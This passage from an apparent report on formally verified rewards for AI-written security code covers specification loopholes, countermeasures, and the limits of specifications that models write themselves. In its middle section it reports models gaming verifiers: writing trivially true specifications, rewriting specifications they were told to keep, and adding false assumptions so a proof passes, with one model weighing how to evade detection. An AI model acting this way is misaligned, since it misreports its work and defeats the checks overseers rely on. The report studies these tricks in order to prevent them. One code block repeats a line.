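method WriteAt(buf: array<int>, n: int)
    requires n > 64 && n < 10     // true of no number
    modifies buf
{ buf[n] := 0; }
```

A third way is to assume the difficult part. Dafny accepts a lemma marked as an axiom without a proof:

```dafny
lemma {:axiom} InRange(i: int)
    ensures 0 <= i < 64           // false, but assumed

method WriteAt(buf: array<int>, i: int)
    requires buf.Length == 64
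    modifies buf
    modifies buf
{ InRange(i); buf[i] := 0; }
```

Finally, a program can satisfy a sensible specification uselessly. This version of `handle_message` never writes outside a buffer and never crashes:

```c
void handle_message(const unsigned char *msg)
{
    return;
}
```

Models do use such shortcuts. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model trained to write Dafny specifications for existing code learned to write weak ones that were trivially true. Ma and colleagues found that their models, before training, broke the rules in 10% to 45% of DafnyBench submissions, mostly by rewriting a specification they had been told not to change. In one task, the model recognized that the specification was impossible to meet and added an assumption, and the verifier reported a complete proof. After the penalty, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would escape detection.

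### Countermeasures

The most important defence is to keep the specification out of the model's control. Ma and colleagues extract the specification from each submission and compare it with the original, ignoring differences in layout. In the large model's DafnyBench runs, violations fell to almost zero once they no longer earned a reward. *SeVerus* (2026), a benchmark for Rust proofs, also requires the executable code to stay byte-for-byte identical.

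Developers also have to ban assumptions that stand in for proofs. Ma and colleagues search Dafny and Nagini programs for every construct that lets a program skip a proof, which works only if their list of constructs is complete. Lean makes this easier because it can report all the axioms a proof depends on. Serbanuta and colleagues accept only Lean's three standard axioms, which also excludes `native_decide`, the option that made the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem possible. But an axiom check would miss the bug that allowed a Lean proof of 0 = 1, because that proof's report listed no unusual axiom. Training could reward a model for finding such bugs, so developers should also recheck successful proofs with an independent checker.

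Fixing a specification doesn't help if it was weak to begin with. Mutation tests look for weakness by altering a correct program or its output and requiring the specification to reject the result. For the input 3, 1, 2, three possible specifications of `Sort` accept the following outputs:

| Specification | 1, 2, 3 (correct) | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length is at least 0 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
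| Ascending order | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Ascending order, same numbers as the input | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |

Testing a specification against the correct output matters too, because a contradictory precondition rules out every input. VeriContest includes cases with correct outputs and cases with wrong ones. When Serbanuta and colleagues translated its specifications for their verifier, these cases confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translations. For the rest, the tests were missing, too slow or unsuitable, and a model reviewed either every translation in a group or a sample of them. Like any tests, mutations can reveal only the weaknesses that the chosen alterations happen to exercise.

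Functional tests rule out programs that do nothing. Bursuc and colleagues run the tests only after the proof succeeds and hide them from the model, which could otherwise easily write code that handles only the tested cases.

A model also needs an honest way to respond to an impossible task. *WybeCoder* (2026) lets the model prove that no program could meet the specification. If training had rewarded such proofs, the model in Ma and colleagues' example would have had less incentive to cheat.

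### Which security goals have specifications

How well this reward suits a defender depends on how much someone has to write down before training can start. Roughly in order of difficulty:

| Goal | What someone has to write |
|---|---|
| Memory safety and no crashes | Almost nothing, since the language defines the errors |
| Constant-time code | Which inputs are secret, and what the processor may leak |
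| Cryptography | The mathematical definition in the standard |
| Parsers and file formats | Which inputs are valid, and what each one means |
| Access control | Who may do what to which data |
| Business logic | Rules that often exist only in people's heads |
| A whole deployed system | All of the above, plus its settings, hardware, suppliers and staff |

A verifier generates the proof obligations for memory safety itself, as Ma and colleagues' safety category shows, and functional tests can make sure the program does something. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs that fuzz tests never crash needed little more. A developer could start training for memory safety today with any code that has tests. The benefit would vary, since memory errors account for most of the vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used but only a small share of the vulnerabilities in curl.

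Cryptography and file formats usually have a published standard, so the work consists mainly of translating it. The disputed errors in libcrux's specification suggest that even experts can get this wrong. For access control, the rule may be short. If only owners may delete their files, the specification is

$$\forall u\,\forall f\quad \mathrm{deletes}(u,f)\Rightarrow \mathrm{owner}(f)=u.$$

This still depends on how the program records owners. It also permits a program that never deletes anything, so the developer has to add a rule that owners' deletion requests succeed.

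Business logic is harder because the right answer may not exist yet. Suppose a shop sells three shirts for the price of two, and a customer returns one. The shop could refund a third of what the customer paid, or nothing, since two shirts would have cost the same. If the program refunds the full price of one shirt, customers can get the remaining two for the price of one. The shop has to decide whether that is a vulnerability or a generous policy before a verifier can check the program.

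An existing program can serve as the standard in place of a written specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), AI agents rewrite Lean functions to run faster and prove that each new version behaves like the old one. They produced 156 verified improvements for VERINA's 189 tasks. The same kind of proof could help a company move old code to a safer language. But if the shop's old program gives refunds that the shop never intended, a new program that behaves exactly like it will give them too.

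### When models write the specifications

More of these goals might become achievable if models could write specifications. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a description of 47 RISC-V processor instructions and had it build a program that executes them. Within 30 minutes, the model wrote 1,859 lines of specifications, code and proofs in Rocq. The specification for one jump instruction defines where the program continues and which return address it saves. It also requires memory and all other registers to stay unchanged, because otherwise code could jump to the right place and meet the specification while corrupting other data.

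In this case the model did make a specification easier to write, and a reader can compare it with the processor's manual. The program's input and output code has no proof. It passed 265 tests, which a model also wrote, and 12 hours of fuzzing.

Models are still worse at writing specifications than code. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the problem description in 92% of cases, but a correct specification in only 48%. People also write many faulty specifications, including 80 in CLEVER. Sosso and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 produced a valid specification for 159 of CLEVER's 161 tasks over several attempts, although models did most of the judging.

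The remaining disagreements are more worrying for security. For 13 of CLEVER's tasks, the model's specification and the hidden one were both defensible but meant different things. Sosso and colleagues classified the causes of such mismatches, and about half concerned inputs at the edge of what the function should accept. Attackers look for these inputs, such as an empty message or a length of zero. If a model proves the code against one reading, the proof will succeed even if the users wanted the other.

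So models extend the reward to goals that already have an authoritative description, where the main obstacle was formalising it. Where no such description exists, they have to guess what is intended, so the unchecked judgement is in the specification instead of the code. This would still help if specifications were much easier to review than programs. In DafnyBench the typical specification is 16 lines long. But in the SWE-Proof tasks where the model only has to complete the proof, specifications average 122 of the 158 lines it sees, so reviewing only the specification still means reading most of the lines.

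Training a model to write specifications also requires a reward that a proof checker can't supply. *Re:Form* adds a reward for logically stronger specifications, which discourages empty ones, but a stronger specification can still state the wrong rule. Fang and Xiong's system asks the user whenever it detects that a requirement leaves a choice open, but in training, someone would have to answer those questions before the model starts on the proof.
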